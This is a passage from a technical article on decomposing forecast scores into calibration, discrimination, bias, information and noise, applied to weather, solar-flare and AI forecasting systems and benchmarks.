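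Merkle and Hartman weight each daily forecast by 1/(J·d), where J is the number of questions and d is the number of days the question was open, so that every question counts equally. Murphy's identity still holds if you replace each group's share of the cases with its total weight and use the same weights to calculate the event rates. On a scale that adds the errors for all possible answers, the system with the best discrimination (0.607) had the worst miscalibration (0.198) and the worst overall score (0.353). The system with the best overall score (0.320) had almost the same discrimination (0.597) but less miscalibration (0.149).

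The other complication is that the questions have no common event. A question about whether a president will stay in office could just as well ask whether the president will leave, and rewording it changes the base rate. Merkle and Hartman repeatedly choose at random which answer counts as the event and average the resulting terms. For yes/no questions, this gives an artificial base rate of about 50%. They also describe defining the event as a change from the status quo, for questions that have a status quo.

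Random labelling can recreate the two islands. Suppose the status quo holds in 90% of cases, and a forecaster always gives it a 0.9 probability. After random labelling, half of the forecasts are 0.9 and half are 0.1, so RES is 0.16 and the skill score is 0.64. If the event is always a change in the status quo, every forecast is 0.1, and RES and the skill score are both zero.

Some of this credit may be deserved. Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 would be very useful to a traveller who knew neither island's climate, and a forecaster who knows that the status quo usually holds has learned something many people overlook. Grouping cases by both category and forecast separates knowledge of base rates from the ability to tell cases within a category apart, because RES is then the variance of the categories' base rates plus the average RES within categories. On the islands, this is 0.16 + 0. In the earlier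 example where B gave 0.1 to every political question and 0.9 to every economic one, it is 0.04 + 0. B's entire advantage over A would then be knowing which topic had more events, which helps only users who don't already know the topics' base rates.

Allen, Ferro and Kwasniok (2023) developed a decomposition that measures a forecast's biases and sources of information under different conditions. They applied it to Swiss temperature forecasts and used the results to choose what information to add to a statistical correction, which improved the forecasts.

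### The order of checks

A change in the mix of categories can look like a change in the forecaster. If three-quarters of the cases came from the island with the 10% base rate instead of half, the combined hit rate at a threshold of 0.5 would fall from 0.90 to 0.75, and the AUC from 0.90 to 0.86. The forecasts and the weather on each island would be the same as before. This is why the comparison of two records should proceed in the following order:

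1. *Compare the base rates*, overall and in each category, along with each category's share of the cases. If only the shares have changed, reweight one record to match the other before comparing scores.
2. *Compare hit and false alarm rates within categories*, using the same thresholds. If they are stable, a change in base rate is enough to explain worse REL and RES. If both rates have risen or both have fallen while AUC is stable, the forecaster may have become more or less willing to give high probabilities. If the hit rate has fallen and the false alarm rate has risen, either the forecaster has become worse at separating cases or the cases have become harder.
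3. *Compare calibration after the prior correction*, if step 2 supports label shift. Correct the old event rate after each forecast for the new base rate, and compare it with the new event rate. A difference larger than chance would explain is evidence of a further change. If the event rates match without the correction but the hit and false alarm rates do not, the mix of cases has probably changed.

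If step 2 doesn't show whether the forecaster or the cases changed, the researcher can run the old and new versions of the model on the same cases. This is usually easy for an AI judge. For an AI forecaster, the questions must be too recent for either version to have access to the answers.

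## Checking the diagnosis under the log score and at decision thresholds

The decompositions so far have used the Brier score, under which A and B tie at 0.25. Under the log score, A gets 0.693 and B gets 0.765, which is worse. This section therefore checks whether the diagnosis of each forecaster also holds under the log score and at the probabilities where users make decisions.

### The same split for every proper score

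In *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, Bröcker (2008) shows that every strictly proper score splits into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. DeGroot and Fienberg had already separated calibration from refinement for yes/no events, and Bröcker's decomposition also covers questions with more than two possible answers.

Let s(x, q) be the expected score of a forecast x when the event has probability q. The proof uses two quantities:

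e(q) = s(q, q)

d(x, q) = s(x, q) − s(q, q)

The first, the entropy, is the expected score of someone who knows q and states it. The second, the divergence, is the extra penalty for stating x instead. If the score is strictly proper, the divergence is zero when x = q and positive otherwise.

In group k the forecast is xₖ and the event happened in a share ȳₖ of cases, so the group's mean score is e(ȳₖ) + d(xₖ, ȳₖ). A constant forecast of the base rate would score e(ȳₖ) + d(ȳ, ȳₖ) in the same group, and e(ȳ) over the whole record. Averaging both over the groups and subtracting one from the other gives

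mean score = Σ (nₖ/n) d(xₖ, ȳₖ) − Σ (nₖ/n) d(ȳ, ȳₖ) + e(ȳ)

 = MCB − DSC + UNC

Only the formulas for d and e change from score to score.

| Score | Divergence d(x, q) | Entropy e(q) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | (x − q)² | q(1 − q) |
| Log | q ln(q/x) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − x)) | −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) |

The log score's divergence is relative entropy, and its entropy is Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Weijs, Schoups and van de Giesen (2010), in *Why hydrological predictions should be evaluated using information theory*, interpret DSC as the correct information in the forecasts and MCB as the wrong information. They measure both in bits, using base-2 logarithms. The numbers here use natural logarithms, so A's 0.693 equals one bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

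| Forecaster | Log score | MCB | DSC | UNC | Score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.693 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| B | 0.765 | 0.178 | 0.086 | 0.673 | 0.587 |

B's forecasts contain about twice as much wrong information as correct information, so someone who takes them at face value does worse than someone who knows only the base rate. After recalibration, B is well ahead of A. The diagnosis is the same as under the Brier score, and only the overall ranking differs. Bröcker points out that no general rule predicts how a score will rank two miscalibrated forecasters, even when one has all the information the other has.

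### Why the log score is harder on B

A's forecast of 0.5 and B's forecast of 0.1 are each ten percentage points from the observed share. The Brier penalty is 0.01 for both, because it depends only on the size of the gap. The log score penalizes the same gap more near 0 or 1, so the penalty is 0.020 for A and 0.044 for B. B's forecast of 0.9, for events that happened 60% of the time, has a log score penalty of 0.311.

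B's forecasts were on the correct side of 0.5 for 70 of the 100 questions. Compared with a forecast of 0.5, a forecast of 0.1 or 0.9 improves the Brier score by 0.24 when it is on the correct side and worsens it by 0.56 when it is not, so B matches A's Brier score when it is right exactly 70% of the time. The log score improves by 0.588 or worsens by 1.609, so B would have to be right 73% of the time to match A.

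### One forecast of zero

The solar-flare system ASSA has an infinite log score because it gave zero probability to an outcome that then occurred. Its MCB is also infinite, but Dimitriadis and colleagues report a DSC of 0.085, the lowest of the four systems, as it was under the Brier score. DSC stays finite because recalibration replaces each forecast with the observed share of events in its group, and that share can't be zero if the group contains an event.

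That protection applies only to the outcomes used for the fit. If the event happened in none of the cases a forecaster rated least likely, isotonic regression assigns those cases a probability of exactly 0. If the event then happens in one such case in the next record, the corrected forecaster's log score is infinite. Platt scaling never turns a probability strictly between 0 and 1 into 0 or 1.

The Brier and log scores conflicted more sharply in a contest on stronger flares, which occurred on only 3.5% of days. One system, NICT, issued only forecasts of 0 and 1. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that it had by far the best Brier score of 17 systems but an infinite log score.

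Researchers disagree about whether the infinite penalty is reasonable. Roulston and Smith (2002), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts using information theory*, relate the log score to the returns from bets placed in proportion to the stated probabilities. A gambler who reinvests all the winnings and bets nothing on the winning horse has no money left to bet again, so an infinite penalty fits that case. Weijs and colleagues defend the penalty for judging and training forecasting models, since a forecaster shouldn't rule out something possible. But they also describe a reservoir operator who prepares for an inflow of 200 cubic metres per second and gets 210, and who is almost fully prepared even though the forecast was wrong. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, rejected the log score because it treats small differences between small probabilities as very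 serious.

The usual workaround is clipping, which raises every forecast below some limit, such as 0.01, to that limit and lowers every forecast above 0.99 to 0.99. The mean log score is then finite, but it depends on the limit. In a record of 100 questions, one event that happened after a forecast of zero adds 0.046 to the mean if the limit is 0.01 and 0.138 if it is one in a million. A's lead over B is 0.071, so the choice of limit could decide a comparison this close.

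Clipping also hides the difference between a forecaster who says 0.001 and one who says 0, since both get the same score. The clipped score is still proper, but no longer strictly proper. Anyone who clips should therefore fix the limit in advance, report how many forecasts it changed, and list any outcomes the forecaster had called impossible.

Some forecasts are 0 or 1 only because they are the share of a judge's votes over a few runs. The half-case correction described earlier for d′ changes the forecast from ten votes out of ten from 1 to 10.5/11, or about 0.95.

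### A score for each decision threshold

Many users need a forecast only to decide whether to act. Loveday and colleagues give the example of a city that cancels its New Year's Eve fireworks if the chance of a thunderstorm exceeds 60%. If a team publishes an answer only when an AI judge gives it more than a 70% chance of being correct, the team's decision threshold is 0.7.

The elementary score measures how well the forecasts serve a user with threshold θ:

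- 2θ for a false alarm (x > θ and the event does not happen)
- 2(1 − θ) for a miss (x < θ and the event happens)
- 2θ(1 − θ) if the forecast equals θ
- 0 otherwise

These are twice the losses in Hand's argument about AUC. For the team with a threshold of 0.7, publishing a wrong answer is 7/3 times as bad as withholding a correct one.

A Murphy curve plots the mean elementary score against the threshold θ, and the area under it is the Brier score. For example, a forecast of x for an event that doesn't happen has an elementary score of 2θ at every threshold below x and 0 above it, so the area is x². The table gives the height of the curve at three thresholds.

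| Threshold | A | B | B after recalibration | Constant 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

At 0.5, B's miscalibration does no harm. B's 0.1 and 0.9 lie on the same sides of the threshold as the true rates of 20% and 60%, so the user makes the same decisions with or without the correction. (A's forecast lies exactly on this threshold, so its score is halfway between those for always acting and never acting.)

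At a threshold of 0.15, B's users don't act on the lower group, although its event rate of 20% means they should. Their ten misses, at 0.85 each, give a loss of 8.5, while acting would have caused 40 false alarms at 0.15 each, a loss of 6. At a threshold of 0.7, they act on the upper group when they shouldn't. This causes 20 false alarms and a loss of 14, while not acting would have caused 30 misses and a loss of 9. Recalibrating B would prevent both mistakes, but B would then do only as well as the constant forecast at these two thresholds, because the best decision at each is the same for both groups.

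The curves also show why A and B tie under the Brier score. B does better at thresholds between 0.2 and 0.6, and A does better from 0.1 to 0.2 and from 0.6 to 0.9. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so these advantages cancel. The log score weights each threshold in proportion to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is greatest near 0 and 1, so A's advantages count for more.

Delong and Wüthrich explain that if one forecaster's curve is never above another's, that forecaster is at least as good under every proper score. Among the solar-flare systems, NOAA's forecasts beat ASSA's in this way. The MCSTAT and ASSA curves cross, with MCSTAT better at thresholds up to about 0.3 and ASSA better above 0.5, so a buyer that can't recalibrate the forecasts should choose between them based on its decision threshold.

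### Scoring only the cases where a rare event happened

It is tempting but misleading to judge forecasters of a rare, serious event only on the cases where it happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) cites the Italian seismologists prosecuted for failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. A court convicted six scientists in 2012, and Italy's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015.

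Scoring forecasts only on cases where the event happened rewards exaggeration because it never counts false alarms. The Brier score on those cases is (1 − x)², where x is the forecast, so a forecaster scores best by always saying 1. The event happened in only 20 of B's 200 questions, so always saying 1 would earn a perfect score on those 20 and leave 180 false alarms uncounted. B's corrected forecasts are 0.04 and 0.20, the actual event rates in its two groups.

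| Forecasts | Brier score, 20 events only | Brier score, all 200 questions | Elementary score at 0.05, all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's original 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.090 |
| Corrected 0.04 and 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.084 | 0.078 |
| Always 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.090 |

Restricting the record to events reverses the order of all three. Keeping non-events but giving events extra weight causes a milder version of the same problem. Lerch and colleagues explain that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. If events count ten times as much as non-events, a forecaster who believes the chance is 10% gets the best expected Brier score by forecasting 53%.

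Their simulation shows the effect on forecasts of a quantity. An ideal forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance, while an "extremist" used the same information but added 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast. The extremist's mean squared error was 6.96, against 0.67 for the ideal forecaster. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. The reversal disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, because the ideal forecaster then predicts the extremes too.

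Hit rates reported without false alarm rates have the same weakness. Selecting cases by forecast is safe, because leaving out days with other forecasts doesn't change how often the event follows a forecast of 0.9.

The choice of which cases to score has affected conclusions about AI weather models. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them with HRES, the European weather centre's physics-based model, on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. The forecasts were single values, such as a temperature. When the researchers scored only the cases that broke a record, HRES was generally best, as an earlier study had found.

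HRES did well on this test partly because it predicted more records. It missed 47% of the heat records, compared with 73% for Aurora, one of the AI models. But 65% of the heat records HRES predicted did not occur, compared with 29% of those Aurora predicted.

As an alternative, Biegert and colleagues used a threshold-weighted squared error, which covers every case but is zero when neither the forecast nor the outcome breaks the record. Under this score, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times, and Aurora was generally best. Decomposing the score showed the models had similar discrimination and differed mainly in miscalibration, which grew sharply for HRES at longer lead times. In another test, the researchers recalibrated all the forecasts before scoring them, and HRES no longer had a consistent advantage.

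The study doesn't present the threshold-weighted error as the final answer, and it leaves open whether a better measure exists for single-value forecasts of extremes. The penalty is 12 when the forecast is two degrees above the record and the outcome is two degrees below it, but only 4 when the forecast is two degrees below and the outcome is two degrees above. Few users who fear a missed heatwave more than a false alarm would want that weighting. The measure may also favour AI models trained to minimize squared error.

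Users of probability forecasts can choose a threshold based on how bad a miss is for them relative to a false alarm. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 0.05, as in the last column of the table. At that threshold, B's corrected forecasts beat both the originals and the constant forecast of 1, each of which leads to action on every question and so to 180 false alarms.

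## Separating bias, information and noise in repeated forecasts

A language model often gives different probabilities when it answers the same question twice. Murphy's identity has no term for this variation, so the resulting loss in score appears partly as higher miscalibration and partly as lower discrimination. A forecaster whose only fault is inconsistency can therefore look both overconfident and poorly informed.

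Suppose a model's forecasts match B's corrected forecasts, 0.2 for half of the questions and 0.6 for the other half, except that each run randomly adds or subtracts 0.2.

| Stated probability | Share of forecasts | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 60% |

REL is 0.02, up from 0 for the steady forecasts, and RES is 0.02, down from 0.04. The Brier score rises from 0.20 to 0.24, which is no better than always forecasting the base rate, and the AUC falls from 0.71 to 0.66. Recalibrating the single runs would lower the Brier score only to 0.22, but averaging many runs of each question would recover the steady forecasts of 0.2 and 0.6 and their score of 0.20.

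### The variance between runs

With repeated runs, one can measure the cost of this variation directly. If K runs on one question give probabilities p₁, …, p_K with an average of p̄, then

(1/K) Σ (pₖ − y)² = (p̄ − y)² + (1/K) Σ (pₖ − p̄)²

The mean Brier score of the runs equals the Brier score of the average forecast plus the variance between runs. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives a short proof. Each error pₖ − y equals (p̄ − y) + (pₖ − p̄). When we square this sum and average over the runs, the cross term vanishes because the deviations from p̄ average to zero.

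For example, runs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 average 0.5.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean of the runs | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | – | 0.5 |
| Squared error if the event happens | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.337 | 0.25 |
| Squared error if it does not | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.337 | 0.25 |

The difference of 0.087 is the variance between the runs, and it is the same whether or not the event happens. Under the log score, averaging these runs also helps in both cases, but by 0.18 if the event happens and 0.32 if it doesn't. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) explains that each score has its own matching way of combining forecasts. For squared error it is the ordinary mean, and for the log score it is the mean of the log odds, which here gives a combined forecast of 0.53 and a gain of 0.25 in either case.

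A few runs understate the variance, because their average moves with them. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), which separates variation between a model's samples from variation between questions, stresses the need for a correction. Dividing by K − 1 instead of K gives 0.13 for the three runs. If σ² is this corrected variance, averaged over many questions, the expected score of an average of m independent runs is

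score with unlimited runs + σ²/m

Averaging five runs therefore achieves 80% of the possible gain, and averaging ten achieves 90%. On ForecastBench, a randomly chosen run of the *AIA Forecaster* system scored 0.1182 in one comparison and 0.1199 in another, while the mean of ten runs scored 0.1140. By this formula, the spread between its runs was typically seven or eight percentage points, and averaging more than ten runs would improve the score very little.

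How much repeated forecasts vary depends on the system. When Kevin Murphy had search agents keep a structured summary of their evidence and current probability, the average standard deviation between runs on prediction-market questions fell from 0.094 to 0.030 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.105 to 0.032 for Gemini 3 Flash, but rose slightly for GPT-5.4. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a model made three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses, and about 96% of the variance was between responses rather than between repetitions.

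### What repeated runs can't separate

Forecasts can differ between runs because the agent found different evidence. Kevin Murphy's agent made five forecasts of whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. They averaged 0.57, but one was 0.28 because in that run the agent worked out that the site used static map images, which are slow to change. The name did not appear. The average forecast scored 0.325, which was better than the five forecasts' mean score of about 0.36 but much worse than the 0.28 forecast, which scored 0.078.

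Runs can also share the same mistake, and so can different models. If several models' errors are equally large, average zero and have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, averaging any number of these models removes at most 20% of the squared error. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising outcome adds to every model's error.

Adding a second model can still help more than running the same model again. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tried 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 questions. They used a scale where a forecast of 50% earns 0 points and a perfect one earns 100. The best combination had two forecasts from a fine-tuned open model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only third best alone, but leaving it out lowered the score most, by 1.7 points, because its forecasts were less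 like the other models'. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points. The researchers chose and scored the combination on the same questions and gave no confidence intervals, so these differences are only rough.

### The BIN model

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, introduced a model that separates variation related to the outcome from variation that isn't. They illustrate the idea with two tosses of a fair coin, where the event is two heads:

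- Someone who sees the first toss says 0 after tails and 0.5 after heads. These forecasts vary only because of *information*.
- Someone who sees the same toss but thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 0 or 0.6. The average is 0.3 instead of 0.25, which is *bias*.
- Someone who sees two results, without realizing that one is from an unrelated coin, says 1 after two heads and 0 otherwise. The average is still 0.25. But the variance is 0.1875 and the covariance with the outcome only 0.0625, and the other 0.125 is *noise*. It raises the expected Brier score from 0.125 to 0.25.

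Since probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, a large bias leaves less room for noise, which makes the two hard to separate. The BIN model therefore uses hidden variables without such limits. The event happens if Z\*, the sum of all relevant signals, is positive. The forecaster sees only Z, an imperfect reading of those signals:

Z\* ~ N(μ\*, 1)

Z ~ N(μ\* + μ, γ + δ), with Cov(Z, Z\*) = γ

stated probability = Φ(Z / √(1 − γ))

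Here N(a, b) is a normal distribution with mean a and variance b, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The base rate is Φ(μ\*).

| Parameter | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| μ (bias) | How far the readings are too high or too low on average | Any number; 0 is unbiased |
| γ (information) | How closely the readings follow the signals that decide the outcome | 0 (none) to 1 (complete) |
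| δ (noise) | Variance in the readings that has nothing to do with the outcome | 0 upwards |

The formula for the stated probability assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. If they were aware, they would correct for both, and their forecasts would look exactly like those of an unbiased, noise-free forecaster with less information, γ²/(γ + δ). Nobody could then estimate bias, information and noise separately.

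This definition of noise covers more than variation between runs. Satopää and colleagues count overconfidence as noise, because it spreads forecasts more widely than the information justifies. B would have noise in this sense even if it gave the same answers on every run. A model that reliably reacts to an irrelevant detail in a question would also have noise.

Satopää and colleagues fit the model to two groups of forecasters at once, such as trained and untrained people. They start by treating all parameter values as equally likely, then use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a simulation method, to draw values in proportion to how well they explain the forecasts and outcomes. They estimate the probability that one group has less noise as the share of draws in which it does. The model assumes that questions are independent. It also assumes that members of a group differ only by chance, so it describes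 groups rather than individuals.

The last step converts the parameters into Brier points by changing one group's values to the other's, one at a time. The improvement from each change depends on the order. Suppose one group says 0 or 1 at random, for a score of 0.5, and the other is always right. Removing the noise first improves the score by 0.25, and adding information then improves it by another 0.25. Adding information first gains nothing, because the noise still makes the forecasts random, and removing the noise then gains 0.5. BIN averages over all orders, so it attributes 0.375 points of the improvement to removing noise and 0.125 to adding information.

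### Noise in human forecasting

Satopää and colleagues applied BIN to the Good Judgment Project, a group of thousands of forecasters in IARPA's tournament from 2011 to 2015. They used forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved. The table gives each component's contribution as a percentage of the first group's modelled Brier score.

| Comparison | Brier scores | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
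|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals without and with training | 0.21, 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Trained individuals and trained teams | 0.19, 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Trained teams and superforecaster teams | 0.14, 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

Reduced noise contributed most to the improvement each time, even for training designed to reduce bias. But some of this may come from forecasters learning to be less extreme rather than more consistent, since BIN counts both changes as noise reduction. The model also doesn't account for all of the improvement. In the last two rows, the observed scores fell by about 26% and 43%, but the contributions add up to only 18% and 33%.

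### Training one model with five scoring rules

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used BIN to study how the choice of training reward affects GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. For each training question, the model read news summaries from before a cutoff date and made eight forecasts. The training algorithm then raised the probability of forecasts that scored above the average of the eight and lowered the probability of the others.

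Five copies of the model were trained on the same 7,076 questions, each with a different reward. Three used the log, Brier and spherical scores. The other two used scores from the beta family. Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) puts most of its weight near 0.5. All five scores are strictly proper, but they penalize particular errors differently, which can matter when training stops before the model reaches the optimum.

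In the test, each model made five forecasts on each of 965 other questions. The event happened for 28.5% of the questions. The last three rows of the table are percentages of the base model's modelled Brier score.

| Measure | Base model | Brier-trained | Log-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.1861 | 0.1648 | 0.1653 |
| Log score | 0.5585 | 0.5185 | 0.5132 |
| ECE | 0.110 | 0.057 | 0.043 |
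| AUC | 0.725 | 0.751 | 0.741 |
| Gain from less bias | – | 5.8% | 6.1% |
| Gain from more information | – | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| Gain from less noise | – | 0.4% | 2.6% |

The models trained with the Brier and log rewards have almost the same Brier score. According to BIN, both rewards reduced bias by a similar amount, but beyond that the Brier reward mainly added information and the log reward mainly reduced noise. The other rewards did slightly worse, with Brier scores of 0.1677 for Beta(2,8), 0.1680 for spherical and 0.1731 for Beta(8,8). By BIN's estimates, the spherical and Beta(8,8) rewards made the model noisier.

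The main comparison trained each version only once, so chance in training could explain some of the differences. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier versions with three random seeds each. The small lead in Brier score switched to the log-trained models (0.1651, against 0.1662 for the Brier-trained models), and the mean AUCs were identical. The BIN contrast remained. The Brier-trained models gained 2.5% from more information but lost 2.3% from more noise and 1.2% from more bias.

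The repeated forecasts allow a check that doesn't depend on BIN's hidden variables. Taking the median of the five forecasts lowered the Brier score by 0.0073 for the base model, 0.0038 for the Brier-trained one and 0.0026 for the log-trained one. Medians and means scored almost the same in *AIA Forecaster*, so these gains should roughly track the variance between runs. The median also raised AUC more for the Brier-trained model (from 0.751 to 0.771, against 0.741 to 0.752), which fits with it having more information obscured by more noise.

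However, the Brier reward seems to have cut the variance between runs by about half, while BIN shows almost no reduction in noise. BIN is probably also measuring variation that recurs in every run. In the test with three seeds, Turtel and colleagues averaged the five runs before fitting BIN, and the difference in noise remained. Averaging would therefore remove less noise than a user would expect if they read "noise" as "inconsistency between runs".

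BIN's contributions also add up to a modelled improvement that is smaller than the observed one. They total 9.9% for the Brier-trained model and 10.0% for the log-trained one, whereas the observed Brier scores fell by 11.4% and 11.2%. The gap is about as large as the log-trained model's entire gain from information. Response length could also explain the Brier-trained model's extra information, since its responses averaged 1,089 tokens and the log-trained model's averaged 454. The researchers have a stake in both methods. Three work at Lightning Rod Labs, which developed the training method, and the other two, Satopää and Philip Tetlock, helped create BIN. A replication by others, with another base model and several seeds for each reward, would be more convincing.

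### Choosing a repair

The remedy for bias is to recentre the forecasts so that their average matches the base rate. Reduced bias accounts for more than half of the modelled improvement in both trained models. Turtel and colleagues compared these models with the unadjusted base model, so recentring that model's forecasts might have achieved much of the gain without training.

A forecaster that lacks information needs better evidence. *AIA Forecaster* tested its system on 64 prediction-market questions that were still open when it made its forecasts, so the answers couldn't leak. The system's Brier score was 0.100 with web search and 0.361 without. Missing information can't explain the whole difference, because a forecaster with no information can score 0.25 by always answering 0.5. Without search, the system must also have been badly miscalibrated.

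Averaging forecasts helps when the problem is noise. In *Decomposing the effects of crowd-wisdom aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2023) found that simple averages of human forecasts improve accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets also reduce bias and extract more information. If a BIN analysis finds noise but repeated runs of a model agree, averaging more runs won't help. Adding a different model might help, as might recalibration if the apparent noise is overconfidence.

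Averaging should come before recalibration. In the example at the start of this section, the best correction for single runs halves each forecast's distance from 0.4. The averages, 0.2 and 0.6, are already calibrated, so applying this correction to them would change them to 0.3 and 0.5 and worsen the score from 0.20 to 0.21.

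## What the diagnostics show about AI forecasters

As of late 2026, the best AI forecasting systems are about as accurate as the best human forecasters on two large public benchmarks. Both benchmarks report total scores, which don't show how much of a system's error comes from miscalibration and how much from missing information. Studies that make it possible to separate the two have mostly tested older models without web search, and they disagree about whether language models are overconfident or underconfident.

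### Level with the best humans on total scores

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments that compare bots with ten of its professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, on a scale based on the log score. The bots had been 20.03 points behind in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 behind in spring 2026. The latest gap has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a 95% interval of roughly 6 points either way, so either side could still have a real lead of several points.

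A near tie overall can also hide opposite results. In the spring tournament, Metaculus found the bots 2.51 points behind the Pros on 63 yes/no questions and 5.02 behind on 9 multiple-choice questions, but 3.47 ahead on 21 numeric ones. These samples are small. The Pros did better on 64% of all questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

The other benchmark is ForecastBench. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The test of equal accuracy gave a one-sided p-value of 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI. That system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets.

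However, the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions from those the newest systems answered. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares constantly improving systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells superforecasting services, but the institute also accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

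The leading AI forecasters are usually specialized systems that combine several models with search. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) puts general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them.

The Forecasting Research Institute had forecast the date of parity several times by extending past progress in a straight line. *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave late 2026, and *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* gave November 2026. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, gave March 2027, or May 2027 on a different scale. If parity arrived in July 2026, all these dates were too late, although every 95% interval included July.

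The separate forecasts for each type of question were closer. The institute expected AI systems to match the superforecasters in June 2026 on questions generated from datasets and in August on market questions. It reported that they had done so on the dataset questions in May, and that one system had passed the superforecasters on the market questions by July.

### Six models on 3,000 Polymarket questions

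*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* drew its questions from more than 600,000 resolved Polymarket markets in nine subject areas. The study tested four Claude models and two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba. None of the models could search the web, and none was among the newest when the study appeared in September 2026. Half of the questions resolved by the end of 2024 and half after June 2025. The table covers the later half.

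| Model | Brier score | Score of the base rate | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.216 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.216 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.217 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.216 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.216 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | 0.216 | −0.08 |

The Claude models clearly beat the base rate, but only by 0.024 to 0.033. Newer versions did no better in the paired comparisons. Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.017), and the two Sonnet models did not differ significantly. The larger Qwen model beat the smaller one by 0.024.

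A few questions account for much of the difference between the two Opus models. On 34 geopolitical questions, Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.229. Geopolitics, politics and finance together make up about 7% of the questions but account for about 60% of the gap. If many of these questions depended on the same few events, the interval is too narrow.

The study concludes that the subject of a question affects the score far more than the choice of Claude model. Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 0.126 on weather and 0.195 on sports. But the study gives no base rates for the subjects, so the weather score may be better only because the outcomes were more lopsided. Subtracting each subject's UNC would show whether the model was more skilled at forecasting weather than sports.

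The Claude models also made similar errors, with an average correlation of 0.75 between their squared errors on the later questions. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the signed errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 Metaculus questions, and described the three as a single oracle with noise. However, a high correlation doesn't prove that models share mistaken beliefs, since two forecasters who always say 0.4 would have a correlation of 1. The models may just lack the same information.

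### A better score on easier questions

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* also publishes Murphy's three terms for Claude Opus on the questions from before and after the training cutoff.

| Term | Before | After | Effect on the Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| REL | 0.023 | 0.012 | −0.011 |
| RES | 0.048 | 0.034 | +0.014 |
| UNC | 0.233 | 0.215 | −0.018 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 | −0.014 |

The model's score improved by 0.014 on events it could not have read about, but only because UNC fell by 0.018. That fall corresponds to a change in the base rate from about 37% to 31% (or from 63% to 69%). Calibration improved, but discrimination worsened by slightly more, so the model's lead over the base rate shrank from 0.026 to 0.022.

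The other models' results support this reading. All six models scored better on the later questions. The two Qwen models, whose training data ended around October 2023, scored 0.021 and 0.030 better, so the later questions were probably easier for all the models.

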